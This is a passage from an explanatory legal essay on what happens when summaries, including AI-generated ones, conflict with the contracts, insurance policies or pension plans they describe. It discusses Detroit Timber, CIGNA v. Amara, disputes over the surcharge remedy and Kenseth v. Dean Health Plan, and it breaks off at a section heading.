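# When an AI-generated summary conflicts with the contract or policy it summarizes

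## Binding documents, summaries and the ways they conflict

The US Supreme Court publishes its opinions with a short summary, called the syllabus, in front. An official, the Reporter of Decisions, writes the syllabus for the reader's convenience. The Court prints a notice above it, which in *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011), a dispute about a pension plan, reads, "The syllabus constitutes no part of the opinion of the Court." The notice cites *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906).

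Pension plans, insurance policies and consumer contracts are long documents that determine what people can claim. Most people learn about them from something shorter, such as a leaflet, a benefits booklet, an answer on the telephone or, increasingly, text written by an AI system. Sometimes the shorter version is wrong and someone has already acted on it.

In the 1906 case, the federal government had sold 44 tracts of timber land to individual buyers, most of them employees of an Arkansas sawmill company. The company had put up the money and arranged in advance to take the timber, which the statute on such sales did not allow. The Detroit Timber & Lumber Company, unaware of the scheme, then bought the sawmill company's whole business, paying $60,000 and taking on its debts. When the government sued to cancel the titles and recover the value of the timber, its lawyers argued that an earlier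 decision, Hawley v. Diller (1900), settled the matter against a buyer in Detroit's position. They relied on the second paragraph of the Hawley headnote, or syllabus.

In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), the Court rejected the argument based on the *Hawley* headnote for several reasons. The headnote was the reporter's work and expressed his own understanding of the decision. If it referred to a title issued on a fraudulent purchase, *Hawley* involved no such title, because the government had cancelled the suspect purchase and issued title on a new one. The headnote was also "a misinterpretation of the scope of the decision". The company kept the 27 tracts it had acquired and paid nothing more for the timber it had cut on the others.

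In *How Not to Write a Syllabus*, Frank Wagner (2013), a former Reporter of Decisions, traces the Court's current practice to this case. The chambers of the justice who wrote the majority opinion now approve each syllabus before publication. Lawyers still asked Wagner whether they could cite the syllabus instead of the opinion. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought that busy judges and lawyers often had time to read only the syllabus.

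### Contradictions and material omissions

A binding document is the text that creates legal rights and duties, such as a contract, an insurance policy, a pension plan document or the Hawley opinion. A summary is a shorter text, or an answer to a question, from which a reader learns what the binding document contains. The Hawley headnote was a summary, and so is a chatbot's reply about a refund. The issuer is the party whose binding document it is, such as an insurer, an employer or an airline.

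A summary contradicts the binding document when it states something that is incompatible with the document's terms. A material omission leaves out a condition or exclusion that changes what the reader can claim, even if every sentence in the summary is true. Most omissions are harmless, and a summary with none would be about as long as the document.

Take an invented home insurance policy. It covers water damage from burst pipes, and a later clause excludes that damage once the home has stood vacant for more than 30 days in a row. The owner goes abroad for ten weeks, a pipe bursts on day 45, and the repairs cost £30,000. (The sum is realistic. Prestige Underwriting, a British firm, told Insurance Times (2026) that water leaks in unoccupied or holiday homes had cost more than £20,000 in 41.4% of that year's claims and more than £50,000 in 22.4%.)

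If the owner's summary reads "we cover burst pipes while you are away, for up to 60 days", it contradicts the policy. If it reads only "we cover burst pipes", it has a material omission. Both versions overstate the coverage, and the owner discovers the error when the insurer refuses the claim.

Summaries can also promise less than the policy does. A leaflet that puts the limit at 14 days contradicts the policy in the insurer's favour. If the policy had an exception for homes inspected weekly, a leaflet that gave the 30-day exclusion without the exception would also understate the cover. These errors are harder to detect because an owner who believes there is no cover may never make a claim, so there is no refusal to dispute.

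British insurers give customers a summary leaflet called the Insurance Product Information Document. Two complaints to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, closely resemble the invented case. In one, a couple insured with AA Underwriting left for a 76-day trip in November 2024, and a pipe burst in their attic in January. The leaflet and the policy both excluded water leaks after the home had been unoccupied for 30 days, but only the policy explained that "unoccupied" meant not lived in by the owners or someone they had authorised. The couple's daughter had visited several times to water plants and check the rooms. The ombudsman decided that her visits did not count as living there and that AA had applied the exclusion fairly.

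The other complaint concerned an RSA policy with a 60-day limit, whose leaflet also did not mention that anyone had to live in the house. The owner visited regularly. The Financial Ombudsman Service found it reasonable for her to think that she was occupying the house, and was not persuaded that RSA had highlighted the term clearly enough. The same omission therefore counted against one insurer but not the other. The facts probably explain much of the difference, since the daughter came less than once a week. But because whether an omission is material depends on what the reader was doing, nobody can judge it from the leaflet and the policy alone.

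A summary can also state something the binding document does not address. John Chandler Bancroft Davis, the reporter who wrote the Hawley headnote, had earlier written in an 1886 syllabus that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment. The opinion did not address the point. Wagner recounts that Davis had checked the wording with the Chief Justice, who had announced that view before the argument began, and that later decisions still cited the case for the rule. Researchers try to measure the faithfulness of AI summaries, which is the degree to which a summary contains only what the document supports and keeps what changes the document's effect.

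### Which text governs, who pays, and who had to check

Whether the policy governs and whether anyone is liable for a careless summary are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. A ruling that the policy governs means that the insurer owes the owner with the burst pipe nothing under the policy, but someone may still owe the owner compensation for the summary. In Amara, the Supreme Court held that the summary of a pension plan is not part of the plan, but it left the employees other routes to a remedy.

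The compensation need not equal what the summary promised. For the owner who read "we cover burst pipes", the promise was worth £30,000, the amount of the repair bill. Reliance loss is what a person loses by acting, or failing to act, on a wrong summary, so it depends on what the owner would have done with a correct one. If the owner would have paid a house-sitter £600, which would have kept the cover in force, the reliance loss is £29,400, the repair bill less the £600 saved. If the owner would have travelled anyway and taken the risk, the reliance loss is zero.

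A summary that promises too little can cost readers money even if they get everything it promised. An owner who wrongly believes that a home can be left empty for only 14 days, and so pays a house-sitter £200 during a three-week holiday, has lost that £200.

Large sums therefore depend on evidence about what would have happened, and there is usually little of it. The Financial Ombudsman Service considered a similar hypothetical in the AA complaint, though the issue there was what the couple had failed to tell the insurer. AA showed that it would have offered no cover at the outset for an unoccupied home, and that it would have added conditions if it had learned of the absence later. AA was not persuaded that the couple would have met those conditions, given the number of visits and the way they had left the heating, and the ombudsman thought AA had made this assessment fairly. *Unoccupied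 properties*, the service's guidance for insurers, sets out the general approach after a mistake, which is to put the customer back in the position they would otherwise have been in.

Who had to check is a separate question, and in Detroit Timber the answer differed for the government's lawyers and the buyer, Detroit. The lawyers relied on a headnote when they could have read the opinion, and they lost the point. They also argued that Detroit should have gone through the sawmill company's books, where it would have noticed that nearly all the landowners were employees with advances on account. The Court refused to impose that duty. A buyer who sees an apparently valid title and nothing suspicious need not presume that the seller is a wrongdoer and search for proof.

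### The duty to read

Under the traditional duty to read in contract law, a person who agrees to a document is bound by its terms whether or not they read them. An insurer can therefore answer the owner's complaint about the leaflet by pointing to the policy the owner already has.

The policy may have arrived very recently. In a Canadian case that Gambrill (2023) reported for *Canadian Underwriter*, Sarah O'Brien received her policy by email during the conversation in which she arranged the insurance. The policy excluded water damage to a vacant home and defined a newly built house as vacant until someone took up residence. The new house flooded, and the court upheld the exclusion.

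American courts apply the duty to read unevenly. The law blog Property Insurance Coverage Law quotes a researcher who followed the cases for about ten years and found them split about evenly on whether policyholders were responsible for reading their policies. Many of the courts that excused the policyholder reasoned that reading the policy would not have helped because the policyholder was unlikely to understand it. *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Business Law Review*, extends this reasoning to contracts in general, arguing that a contract requires an opportunity to read, which is meaningless without an opportunity to understand.

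*Read But Not Understood?* (Schwarcz, Logue and colleagues, *Virginia Law Review*, 2026) tested whether consumers understand a clear contract term when they are shown it. Other researchers had already shown that most consumers do not read standard contracts, which is arguably a sensible use of their time, but had studied comprehension much less.

The team recruited 2,500 US homeowners who had taken part in buying or renewing a home insurance policy, and analysed 2,440 of them after removing incomplete answers and people who failed an attention check. Each respondent read short descriptions of losses and judged whether a typical policy would cover them. A control group of 974 answered from general knowledge. The other 1,466 also saw the relevant extract from the most common American policy form and were told to decide from that text. There were seven scenarios and four extracts, 756 words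 in all. An answer counted as right if the respondent chose "definitely" or "probably" in the correct direction.

The table gives the results in per cent, adjusted for differences between the groups. "Confident" means very or extremely confident.

| Loss | Does the policy cover it? | Right, without text | Right, with text | Confident, without text | Confident, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
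| Earthquake damage | No | 39 | 72 | 50 | 60 |
| Fire that an earthquake started | Yes | 62 | 37 | 46 | 55 |
| Fall by a customer of a home business | No | 48 | 64 | 36 | 46 |
| Fall by a guest at a social gathering | Yes | 52 | 66 | 39 | 46 |
| Deck collapse, termites unknown to owner | No | 39 | 20 | 32 | 57 |
| Deck collapse, owner knew of termites | No | 59 | 60 | 38 | 60 |
| Electrical fire after owner noticed sparks | Yes | 53 | 21 | 40 | 41 |

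The policy text improved accuracy in three scenarios, made no difference in one and reduced accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points in the other three. Confidence rose in six of the seven scenarios, including two where accuracy fell.

Schwarcz and colleagues think that many people read until they reach an apparent answer, then stop or lose attention. The earthquake extract first grants cover, then excludes earth movement, then restores cover for fire that results from it. Someone who stops at the exclusion will correctly conclude that shaking damage is not covered, but will miss that fire damage is. In the electrical scenario, the word "neglect" seems to settle the matter, but a definition limits it to neglect at or after the time of the loss. The team calls this explanation speculative because its data cannot separate people who stopped reading from people who misunderstood. Some support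 comes from the team's own insurance specialists, who had classed the first deck collapse as covered and changed their minds only after AI models, including OpenAI's o3, picked out a later clause that removed the cover.

Education and experience with insurance made little difference, although only 170 respondents met the study's definition of a sophisticated consumer, too few to reveal a modest advantage. The respondents also had nothing at stake. An owner facing a £30,000 bill might read more carefully, but would also have to find the right clause in a full policy, whereas the study gave respondents the clause.

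The vacancy exclusion has the same structure: the policy grants cover and a later clause limits it. A reader who read only the grant would conclude roughly what the summary says, "We cover burst pipes." If the law requires owners to check a summary like that against the policy, a fair number will check, reach the same wrong answer and feel surer of it.

### Who supplies the AI summary

Schwarcz and colleagues discuss requiring or encouraging firms to offer AI "smart readers" that help customers understand their contracts. An insurer that offers such a tool is also its deployer, the organisation that makes the AI system available to users. The insurer knows which edition of the policy the customer holds, can correct a wrong answer, and decides whether to accept or refuse a claim. A customer who read "we cover burst pipes" in the insurer's own chat window can at least argue that the insurer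 should answer for that statement.

An outside company, such as a comparison site or a search engine, may supply the same sentence if its system summarizes the insurer's policy, perhaps from an old edition or from the leaflet alone. The insurer will reply that it never made the statement. The outside company never promised to pay for the owner's pipes, so an owner who wants compensation from it needs a legal ground other than the policy.

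The owner might instead upload the policy to a general-purpose assistant and ask about the pipes. The insurer then does not know that the summary exists. The company behind the assistant is the deployer, but the owner chose which documents to upload and how to word the question. If the owner uploads only the leaflet, the assistant does not have the definition of "unoccupied" on page 40 of the policy.

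Who supplies a summary also affects whether anyone can check it before readers see it. The Supreme Court has one syllabus for each opinion, and a justice's chambers can read it before publication. An insurer can likewise review an AI-drafted leaflet before publishing it. But a chatbot or assistant composes a new answer to each question, so the customer usually reads it before anyone else can check it.

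## The pension plan summary: CIGNA v. Amara

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal statute that governs most private employers' pension and benefit plans in the United States, requires each plan's administrator to give participants a plain-language document called the summary plan description (SPD). The plan itself is a separate legal document, which employees have little reason to read until something goes wrong.

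Before 2011, if the SPD was more generous than the plan, employees in New York, Connecticut and Vermont could usually hold the employer to the SPD. The federal appeals court for those states, the Second Circuit, had ruled in a 2003 case about Kodak's pension plan that "where the terms of the plan and the SPD conflict, the SPD controls". The trial judge in Amara followed this line of cases (Judge Debra Ann Livingston, *Amara v. CIGNA Corp*, 2014). Several other appeals courts had similar rules, though they disagreed about whether the employee must have relied on the SPD.

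The argument for the rule was fairness. The employer's side produces both texts and can compare them once, before thousands of people read the shorter one. An employee who wanted to compare them would have to obtain the plan, understand it and notice the difference. The homeowners whom Schwarcz and colleagues tested often failed to understand the right clause even when it was in front of them. And if the plan always prevailed, an employer could gain goodwill from an optimistic SPD without providing the benefits it described.

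But under this rule, an innocent mistake in an SPD could commit a pension fund to benefits nobody had budgeted for, and some of the money would go to employees who had never read the SPD.

### What CIGNA told its employees

Until 1998, the insurance company CIGNA paid its retired employees an annuity, a fixed yearly sum for life. For one group, it equalled 1⅔ per cent of average salary over the last five years, multiplied by years of service up to 35, so an employee with 35 years of service received close to 60 per cent of that average. Many employees could also retire at 55 with an annuity that was only somewhat smaller.

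The new plan gave each employee an account instead. CIGNA added between 3 and 8.5 per cent of salary every year, the balance earned interest at a rate tied to government bonds, and the employee took the balance at retirement. CIGNA promised to open each account with a sum equal in value to the pension the employee had already earned.

The U.S. Supreme Court illustrated the calculation with an imaginary employee who joined on his 25th birthday in January 1991 and had an average salary of $100,000. By the end of 1997 he had earned a pension of 7 × 1⅔ per cent of $100,000, or $11,667 a year from the age of 65. Buying that annuity in 2031 would cost about $120,500 if annuities then paid 7 per cent. A deposit of about $24,000 in 1998 would grow to that amount over 33 years at 5 per cent interest.

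CIGNA multiplied this figure by the probability that the employee would live to retirement, 90 per cent in this example, and deposited the result, which was less than $22,000. In exchange, the employee's survivors would receive the account if he died before retirement. In effect, he had traded a tenth of his earned pension for life insurance that he might not have wanted.

CIGNA also left the right to retire early out of the calculation. Janice Amara, the employee the case is named after, had already earned a pension of $1,833 a month from age 55. Her opening balance would have bought her $900 a month at that age.

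Employees also took over the risk that interest rates would fall. If rates averaged 4 per cent instead of 5, and annuities paid 6 per cent instead of 7, the $24,000 would buy only about $8,000 a year. CIGNA would have had to deposit $35,500 to secure the original $11,667.

The plan guaranteed that each employee would receive at retirement either the pension earned by the end of 1997 or the value of the account, whichever was greater. But suppose rates fell as in the Court's example, so that the opening deposit would buy $8,000 a year, and several more years of contributions would buy another $3,000. The account would then provide $11,000 a year, less than the old pension of $11,667. The employee would get $11,667, the same as before those years of work. Pension specialists call this "wear away", and the employees who sued needed six to ten years to catch up.

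CIGNA told its employees about none of these features. It distributed a newsletter, two SPDs and other notices, and promised in them that the new plan would "significantly enhance" the retirement programme. In personal statements it described the opening balance as "the full value of the benefit" earned before 1998, which contradicted the plan's terms. Its silence about wear away was a material omission. CIGNA also wrote that the change would bring it no cost savings, when it saved $10 million a year. (It later said that it had spent the savings on other employee benefits.)

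The trial court found that CIGNA had intentionally misled people. When employees asked for individual comparisons of the old and new pensions, CIGNA declined to provide them. An internal document recorded a "focus on NOT providing employees before and after samples".

Amara and two colleagues sued in December 2001 on behalf of about 25,000 participants. In 2008 Judge Mark Kravitz ruled that CIGNA had violated several ERISA requirements, including section 102(a)'s standard for SPDs. That section requires an SPD to be understandable to the average participant and "sufficiently accurate and comprehensive to reasonably apprise" participants of their rights and obligations under the plan. "Accurate" rules out contradictions with the plan, and "comprehensive" limits omissions, though "sufficiently" and "reasonably" allow the harmless omissions that any summary needs.

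Kravitz presumed that the misleading notices had probably harmed the whole class, without making each employee prove an injury. He gave CIGNA the chance to show otherwise and found that it had not done so. He then rewrote the guarantee in the employees' favour and ordered CIGNA to pay accordingly.

### Why the summary is not the plan

Kravitz based his order on section 502(a)(1)(B) of ERISA, which lets a participant sue for benefits due "under the terms of his plan". At the Supreme Court, the government's lawyers defended his use of that section by arguing that the SPDs were part of the plan. All eight justices who took part rejected the argument in May 2011, and Justice Stephen Breyer gave three reasons in the Court's opinion.

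The Court relied partly on ERISA's wording. The statute requires an administrator to inform participants of their rights "under the plan", which suggests that the information is separate from the plan. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote separately, agreed and added that ERISA repeatedly distinguishes SPDs from the written instruments that make up a plan.

This is a persuasive reading of the statute, but it does not by itself decide which text should prevail in a conflict. A court could treat the SPD and the plan as separate and still give the SPD priority. The problem for the old rule was section 502(a)(1)(B), which provides only the benefits in the plan's terms. A court that preferred the SPD would need authority from another provision.

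Breyer also relied on how ERISA divides responsibility between a plan's sponsor and its administrator. The sponsor, usually the employer, creates the plan and sets out a procedure for amending it. The administrator manages the plan, much as a trustee manages a trust, and issues the SPD. If SPDs were binding, an administrator could change the plan's terms by misstating them.

That concern is real when the sponsor and administrator are separate organisations, since a careless administrator could then spend the sponsor's money. It is much weaker when one company does both jobs, as CIGNA did. That arrangement is not unusual, because ERISA makes the sponsor the administrator whenever the plan names nobody else. Breyer acknowledged that CIGNA filled both roles and answered only that this "is not always the case".

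Breyer's remaining reason was that making every sentence of an SPD binding might lead administrators to "sacrifice simplicity and comprehensibility" and write like lawyers. He compared a will with the summary of a will. The trial court's opinions had taken 109 pages, and he asked readers to imagine how long his own account of the facts would be if he had to include every qualification that a plan's drafter might fear to leave out.

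The Court offered no evidence for this prediction, although the Second Circuit's rule had given employers a reason to write defensively for years. The prediction is most plausible for omissions. If an exclusion left out of the summary loses its legal force, a prudent administrator will include every exclusion. Scalia made the same point when he warned that "the minor omissions appropriate for a summary would risk revising the plan". The prediction is weak for contradictions. CIGNA described the opening balance as the full value of the old pension, and it could have avoided that contradiction by deleting the sentence, without making the summary any longer.

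A narrower rule, under which an SPD bound the employer only where it contradicted the plan, would therefore have avoided most of the complexity that worried the Court. But judges would have had to separate contradictions from omissions, which is not always easy. For example, the line "Your benefit will grow steadily throughout your career", from one of CIGNA's SPDs, could count as a false statement or as a failure to mention the wear-away period.

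### Estoppel, reformation and surcharge

The Court left the employees a remedy in section 502(a)(3) of ERISA, which allows "other appropriate equitable relief" for breaches of the statute or the plan. Equitable relief originally came from courts of equity, which supervised trusts and could order people to do things, rewrite documents or make a trustee repay a loss. Separate courts of law mostly awarded damages. The two systems have since merged, but the Court reads section 502(a)(3) as allowing only remedies that were "typically available in equity" before the merger. Breyer identified three that resembled what Kravitz had ordered.

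Estoppel holds a party to a statement that someone else relied on to their detriment. It puts that person in the position they would have been in if the statement had been true. The employee must show that the statement influenced their actions and that they were harmed as a result. An employee who turned down another job because of CIGNA's assurances might qualify, but one who threw the newsletter away would not.

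In reformation, a court rewrites a document to match what fraud or mistake kept out of it. The employee does not have to have acted on the wrong summary. Equity courts would even reform a contract for someone who negligently missed the problem, as long as the negligence was not too serious. This weakens the duty to read considerably, because a party who deceives another about a document cannot simply reply that the other should have read it.

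Surcharge is money that a trustee, or someone in a trustee-like position, must pay for harm caused by breaching a duty. The employee must prove that the breach caused actual harm, under the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. Reliance is one way to prove harm, but not the only one. Breyer imagined employees who never saw the summary and expected colleagues to tell them if a change was bad for them. If CIGNA had written honest notices, someone in the office would have read them and warned the others.

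Estoppel and surcharge can also yield different amounts. In the invented burst-pipe case, an owner who would have paid £600 for a house-sitter would get the £30,000 that the leaflet promised under estoppel, but £29,400 under surcharge, which is measured by loss. An owner who would have gone away regardless could show neither reliance nor loss and would get nothing under either remedy.

The Court took the case to decide whether "likely harm" was enough for an award. It concluded that the proof required depends on the remedy, so it set aside the judgment and sent the case back for the trial court to choose a remedy.

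### From "greater of A or B" to "A plus B"

Kravitz died in 2012, and Judge Janet Arterton took over the case. She found that the facts would support either reformation or surcharge. She chose reformation because surcharge raised harder questions about whether thousands of people could claim it together. She then ordered the same change that Kravitz had made to the guarantee.

Under CIGNA's plan, an employee received the greater of the pension earned by the end of 1997 and the account balance. Under the reformed plan, the employee receives that pension plus the contributions made to the account since January 1, 1998. The account's opening deposit is excluded because it was CIGNA's conversion of the earlier pension, and including it would pay for the same years twice.

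The reformed plan raises the annual pension from $11,667 to $14,667 for the employee whose later contributions would buy $3,000 a year. If he stayed until those contributions would buy $9,000 a year, the original plan would pay $17,000 (the $8,000 from the opening deposit plus $9,000) and the reformed plan would pay $20,667. Wear away disappears because each year of work increases the pension. Congress has since required this structure for employers that converted to account-based pensions after June 29, 2005.

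Both sides appealed. The employees wanted the old plan back in full, and CIGNA wanted no change. In December 2014 the Second Circuit upheld "A plus B".

CIGNA objected that Arterton had in effect enforced the SPDs as plan terms, which the Supreme Court had just forbidden. Livingston answered that Arterton had used the summaries only as evidence of CIGNA's fraud and of what employees believed they were getting. When one side obtains the other's agreement to a document by fraud, a court can rewrite the document to match what the deceived side was told.

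CIGNA also argued that a court may reform a trust only to reflect its creator's intention, and that CIGNA, as the creator, had never intended to pay "A plus B". Livingston replied that a pension is part of what employees earn for their work, so contract rules apply. CIGNA's theory would let a court correct a plan when the employer had made a mistake about it, but not when it had deceived its staff.

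To obtain reformation, the employees had to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual, that CIGNA had committed fraud or similar misconduct and that they themselves had been mistaken. CIGNA argued that nobody could establish the state of mind of thousands of people at once. But it had sent everyone the same misleading documents, and in its own survey 92 per cent of those who replied said they had read the material thoroughly. It produced no employee who testified to having understood the wear-away problem. Its motive was also clear from the record. Workers at other companies had forced their employers to abandon or soften similar conversions, and CIGNA congratulated itself in a memo for avoiding "any significant negative reaction".

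The court refused to restore the old plan because employees had known it was ending. They had reasonably expected to keep everything they had earned under it and to start earning under the new plan at once, and "A plus B" gave them that.

Livingston limited the ruling in a footnote, writing that it does not entitle participants to reformation whenever a plan communication contains an error. Amara was not a case of "mere mistake", and the court left open what should happen when the sponsor and the administrator are different organisations. Most wrong summaries presumably result from carelessness. If the sponsor intended the plan's terms as written and the administrator merely described them badly, there is neither the fraud nor the shared mistake that reformation normally requires. The employee then has to rely on estoppel or surcharge.

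Payment took years more while the parties argued about interest rates, mortality tables and dates until late 2017, and then about lawyers' fees. By the end of February 2019, more than 17 years after the suit began, CIGNA had paid nearly $30 million in overdue benefits to over 8,900 people, an average of less than $3,400 each. It had also recalculated the pensions of about 27,000 class members, many of whom were not yet due any money.

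The class's lawyers thought CIGNA was still underpaying and asked the trial court to enforce its orders and impose sanctions. They lost, and their appeal came too late to challenge the method of calculation, because they had waited more than a year and the deadline was 30 days (Livingston, 2022, *Amara v. Cigna Corporation*). The appeals court upheld the finding that CIGNA had complied with the judgment. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Bruce and Wright, 2023), the class's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the disputed rulings had cost their clients about $100 million in benefits, a figure that no court has endorsed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

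The lawyers then asked for an accounting or access to CIGNA's records. The trial court refused, and the Second Circuit upheld the refusal on April 24, 2026, in an order a few paragraphs long (*Amara v. Cigna Corp*, 2026). Sessions (2026), in *Your ERISA Watch*, a newsletter from a law firm that represents benefit claimants, recalled titling the report on the 2022 ruling "The End of Amara?" and declined to predict again that the case was over.

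### Scalia's objection and the retreat from surcharge

Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, had agreed in 2011 that the SPD was not part of the plan and thought the Court should have stopped there. The trial court had expressly declined to decide whether section 502(a)(3) applied, and the parties' briefs did not discuss reformation or surcharge. He called the majority's discussion of those remedies "purely dicta", meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and that lower courts need not follow. He wrote that he could not explain the discussion even as an eagerness to show that plan members misled by an SPD would be compensated.

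He also doubted that the remedies fit the case. Reformation corrects a document that fails to express what the parties agreed, but an employee may receive an SPD months after joining the plan, and a later misstatement cannot change what the parties originally intended. He thought estoppel and surcharge were more suitable, but that surcharge would cover only the harm from relying on the SPD or from losing the chance to oppose the change, which would be "far different" from a new pension formula for everyone.

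The Second Circuit allowed reformation of the plan, at least when an employer deceives its staff. Justice Scalia described the Supreme Court's discussion of equitable remedies as dicta, and that description has had more influence.

His opinion also left employers a way to make a summary binding. An SPD cannot amend a plan, he wrote, "unless the plan so provides". Some employers and insurers go further and use one document as both plan and summary. In *Koehler v. Aetna Health* (2012), the Fifth Circuit considered such a document, a certificate of coverage, which describes what a member's health insurance covers. Aetna had refused to pay for a specialist outside its network because it had not approved the referral in advance. The court found the text ambiguous on whether the member needed that approval and reversed a judgment for Aetna. It reasoned that *Amara* had not removed the duty to make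 a summary clear, and here the unclear summary was also the plan.

If a single document serves as both plan and summary, the two cannot conflict, and the insurer has no other text to rely on. But members then have to work through the legal text itself, which Breyer hoped to spare them.

The retreat from surcharge began in the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. The court had accepted surcharge as recently as 2021, but rejected it in *Jody Rose v. PSA Airlines, Inc.* (Richardson, 2023), a dispute about an employer's health plan. LexBlog reports that the court justified the change by citing *Montanile*, a 2016 decision in which the Supreme Court described the relevant part of *Amara* as dicta.

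The disagreement is over the phrase "typically available in equity". Courts of equity and courts of law both heard some kinds of dispute, but only courts of equity heard trust cases. Breyer concluded that surcharge was an equitable remedy because only equity courts could surcharge a trustee. The Fourth Circuit concluded from the same history that surcharge was not "typical", because equity courts could order it only in trusts and other areas reserved to them. The Fourth Circuit's argument has some merit, because surcharge closely resembles the compensatory damages that the Court had refused to allow under section 502(a)(3) in 1993. Breyer answered that the defendant in the 1993 case was not a fiduciary, whereas a plan administrator is much like a trustee, and trustees had always had to compensate for the losses they caused.

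In July 2025 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, joined the Fourth in rejecting surcharge as an equitable remedy, in *Aldridge, et al. v. Regions Bank* (Murphy, 2025). KKLP's *Sixth Circuit Joins Fourth Circuit in Rejecting Surcharge as Equitable Remedy* (2025) recounts how managers at the restaurant chain Ruby Tuesday lost pensions in its bankruptcy. The pensions came from "top hat" plans, which employers reserve for senior or highly paid staff. The court found that no other equitable remedy was available to the managers and dismissed their case. By the managers' count, six other appeals courts still allow surcharge.

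Lower courts already apply the rule to employers' summaries, although neither Rose nor Aldridge was about a misleading SPD. In *Trout v. Meijer* (April 2026), a Michigan case that Sessions reports, the grocery chain Meijer charged employees who used tobacco an extra $20 a week for health insurance unless they completed a programme to help them quit. Meijer described the programme in its benefits guides but left out a required notice that it would accommodate the recommendations of an employee's own doctor. The judge allowed the claim about that omission to proceed, but because of Aldridge the employee could not seek surcharge. He could ask for the return of what he had paid only if he could trace it to a particular fund, which the judge thought might be difficult because Meijer had mixed it with other money.

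The Ruby Tuesday managers asked the Supreme Court to take their case, and in April 2026 the justices invited the government's views, according to the docket for *No. 25-590*. The government replied on August 31 that the Sixth Circuit had "erred in its analysis of surcharge". It still advised the Court not to take the case because the facts were too unusual, according to Mealey's *Government To High Court* (2026). On the same day, the Department of Labor asked the Fifth Circuit for permission to argue in another case that surcharge remains available.

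Unless the Supreme Court resolves the split, the remedy for an honest mistake in an SPD depends partly on where the employee sues. In New York, an employee who can prove that the mistake caused a loss can ask for surcharge. In Virginia or Ohio, the same employee will probably have to prove reliance and argue estoppel. A colleague there who lost just as much but never read the SPD may recover nothing.

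## Wrong answers from benefits help lines: Kenseth and Sullivan-Mestecky

CIGNA misled thousands of employees with the same printed documents, but someone who phones about their own cover gets an answer that other members don't see, and that answer depends partly on how they describe their situation. Two ERISA appeals involved wrong answers given this way. In Kenseth, a patient asked whether her insurer would pay for an operation. In Sullivan-Mestecky, a former telephone company employee asked about a life insurance policy that seemed surprisingly large.

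### The call before the operation

In 1987 a surgeon treated Deborah Kenseth's obesity by stapling her stomach and putting a band around the outlet. Her employer's health plan paid for the operation. The outlet later narrowed, and from 2001 she suffered severe acid reflux, vomiting and several bouts of pneumonia. In November 2005 a surgeon advised a gastric bypass to correct the problem. By then she worked for a different employer, which bought its group health insurance from Dean Health Plan, a Wisconsin insurer with affiliated clinics and hospitals.

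Dean described the cover in a certificate that it revised every year. The 2005 edition excluded surgery for morbid obesity. A separate list of 23 general limitations also excluded services "related to a non-covered benefit or service". In a box in bold type, Dean told members who were unsure about cover to call customer service before having treatment.

Kenseth called on the day she saw the surgeon. Judge Ilana Rovner (2010) recounts in *Kenseth v. Dean Health Plan, Inc.* that Kenseth told the representative, Maureen Detmer, that the operation had to do with the bottom of her esophagus and her acid reflux. Kenseth did not mention her 1987 operation, although she knew the two operations were connected. Detmer briefly put her on hold, then told her that Dean would cover the procedure apart from a $300 copayment.

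Dean learned of the connection from the hospital's paperwork and decided the day after the operation not to pay. An infection put Kenseth back in the hospital for more than two weeks in January, and Dean refused to pay for that stay too. The bills came to $77,974.

### An unclear certificate, no warning and no route to a binding answer

Kenseth tried to hold Dean to Detmer's answer through estoppel and lost. Estoppel usually requires that the party who made the statement knew the relevant facts, and Dean did not know about the 1987 operation when Detmer answered.

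Kenseth also could not recover simply because Detmer was wrong. ERISA places its duties of loyalty and care on fiduciaries, those with discretion over how a plan is run or control over its money. Dean was a fiduciary because it interpreted the certificate and decided claims, but Detmer had no such discretion. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, does not hold a fiduciary liable merely because a clerical employee gave wrong advice. If the plan documents are clear and the fiduciary took care in choosing, training and supervising its staff, the member bears the cost of an occasional mistake.

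The court let Kenseth's claim proceed because the evidence suggested that Dean had met neither condition. To find the answer in the certificate, she would have had to realise that her 2005 bypass was "related to" an operation 18 years earlier, and that the earlier operation counted as "non-covered" even though an insurer had covered it. Rovner thought a layperson might reasonably think the exclusion applied only to what accompanies an excluded operation, such as the hospital stay and medication. Dean itself had paid $1,764.10 in 2004 for a procedure to widen the same outlet. Even Kenseth's doctors disagreed about whether Dean would pay for corrective surgery. Dean added the word "complications" to the exclusion in 2006, after her operation.

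The court did not rule that Dean had misread its certificate. Kenseth lost her internal appeals to Dean but did not sue for benefits under the plan, almost certainly because the certificate gave Dean broad discretion to interpret its terms. An exclusion can therefore be clear enough for an insurer to enforce even if a member would need help to work out whether it applies.

Dean did not train its representatives to warn callers that their answers were not binding. It relied instead on a clause in the certificate that barred oral statements from modifying the benefits. Rovner replied that a lawyer would understand the clause, but that Kenseth was asking what the certificate already provided, not asking Dean to modify it. Detmer handled 30 to 40 calls a day and estimated that up to half were about coverage, so Dean had good reason to expect members to act on what they heard.

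Dean also argued that Kenseth could have written to Dean for confirmation. But Dean had never told members how to get a binding decision, and a former employee testified that no official procedure existed. The member handbook referred members to the certificate, the certificate referred them to customer service, and Detmer referred callers who wanted more detail back to the certificate.

These failures also weakened Dean's argument that Kenseth had a duty to read the certificate. She had not consulted it before she called. Rovner thought this might matter if the certificate had clearly excluded the operation, warned her about the help line or explained how to get an authoritative answer, but it did none of these.

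The court assumed that Dean could give a binding answer before treatment, since Dean had not denied it, and held that a court could then find a duty to tell Kenseth how to get one. It did not decide whether a health insurer must give binding answers, or what an insurer with no way to give them must do. Rovner assumed, for the sake of argument, that Dean could have just told members to read the certificate themselves. She also cited two earlier cases in which insurers that had warned that advance approval did not guarantee payment won.

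If a warning is enough, an insurer can protect itself at little expense without helping the caller much. A way to get an authoritative answer matters more to the member. A warning would have told Kenseth only that Detmer might be wrong, whereas a binding refusal would have let her continue her existing treatment or look for a cheaper hospital.

### What the second ruling allowed

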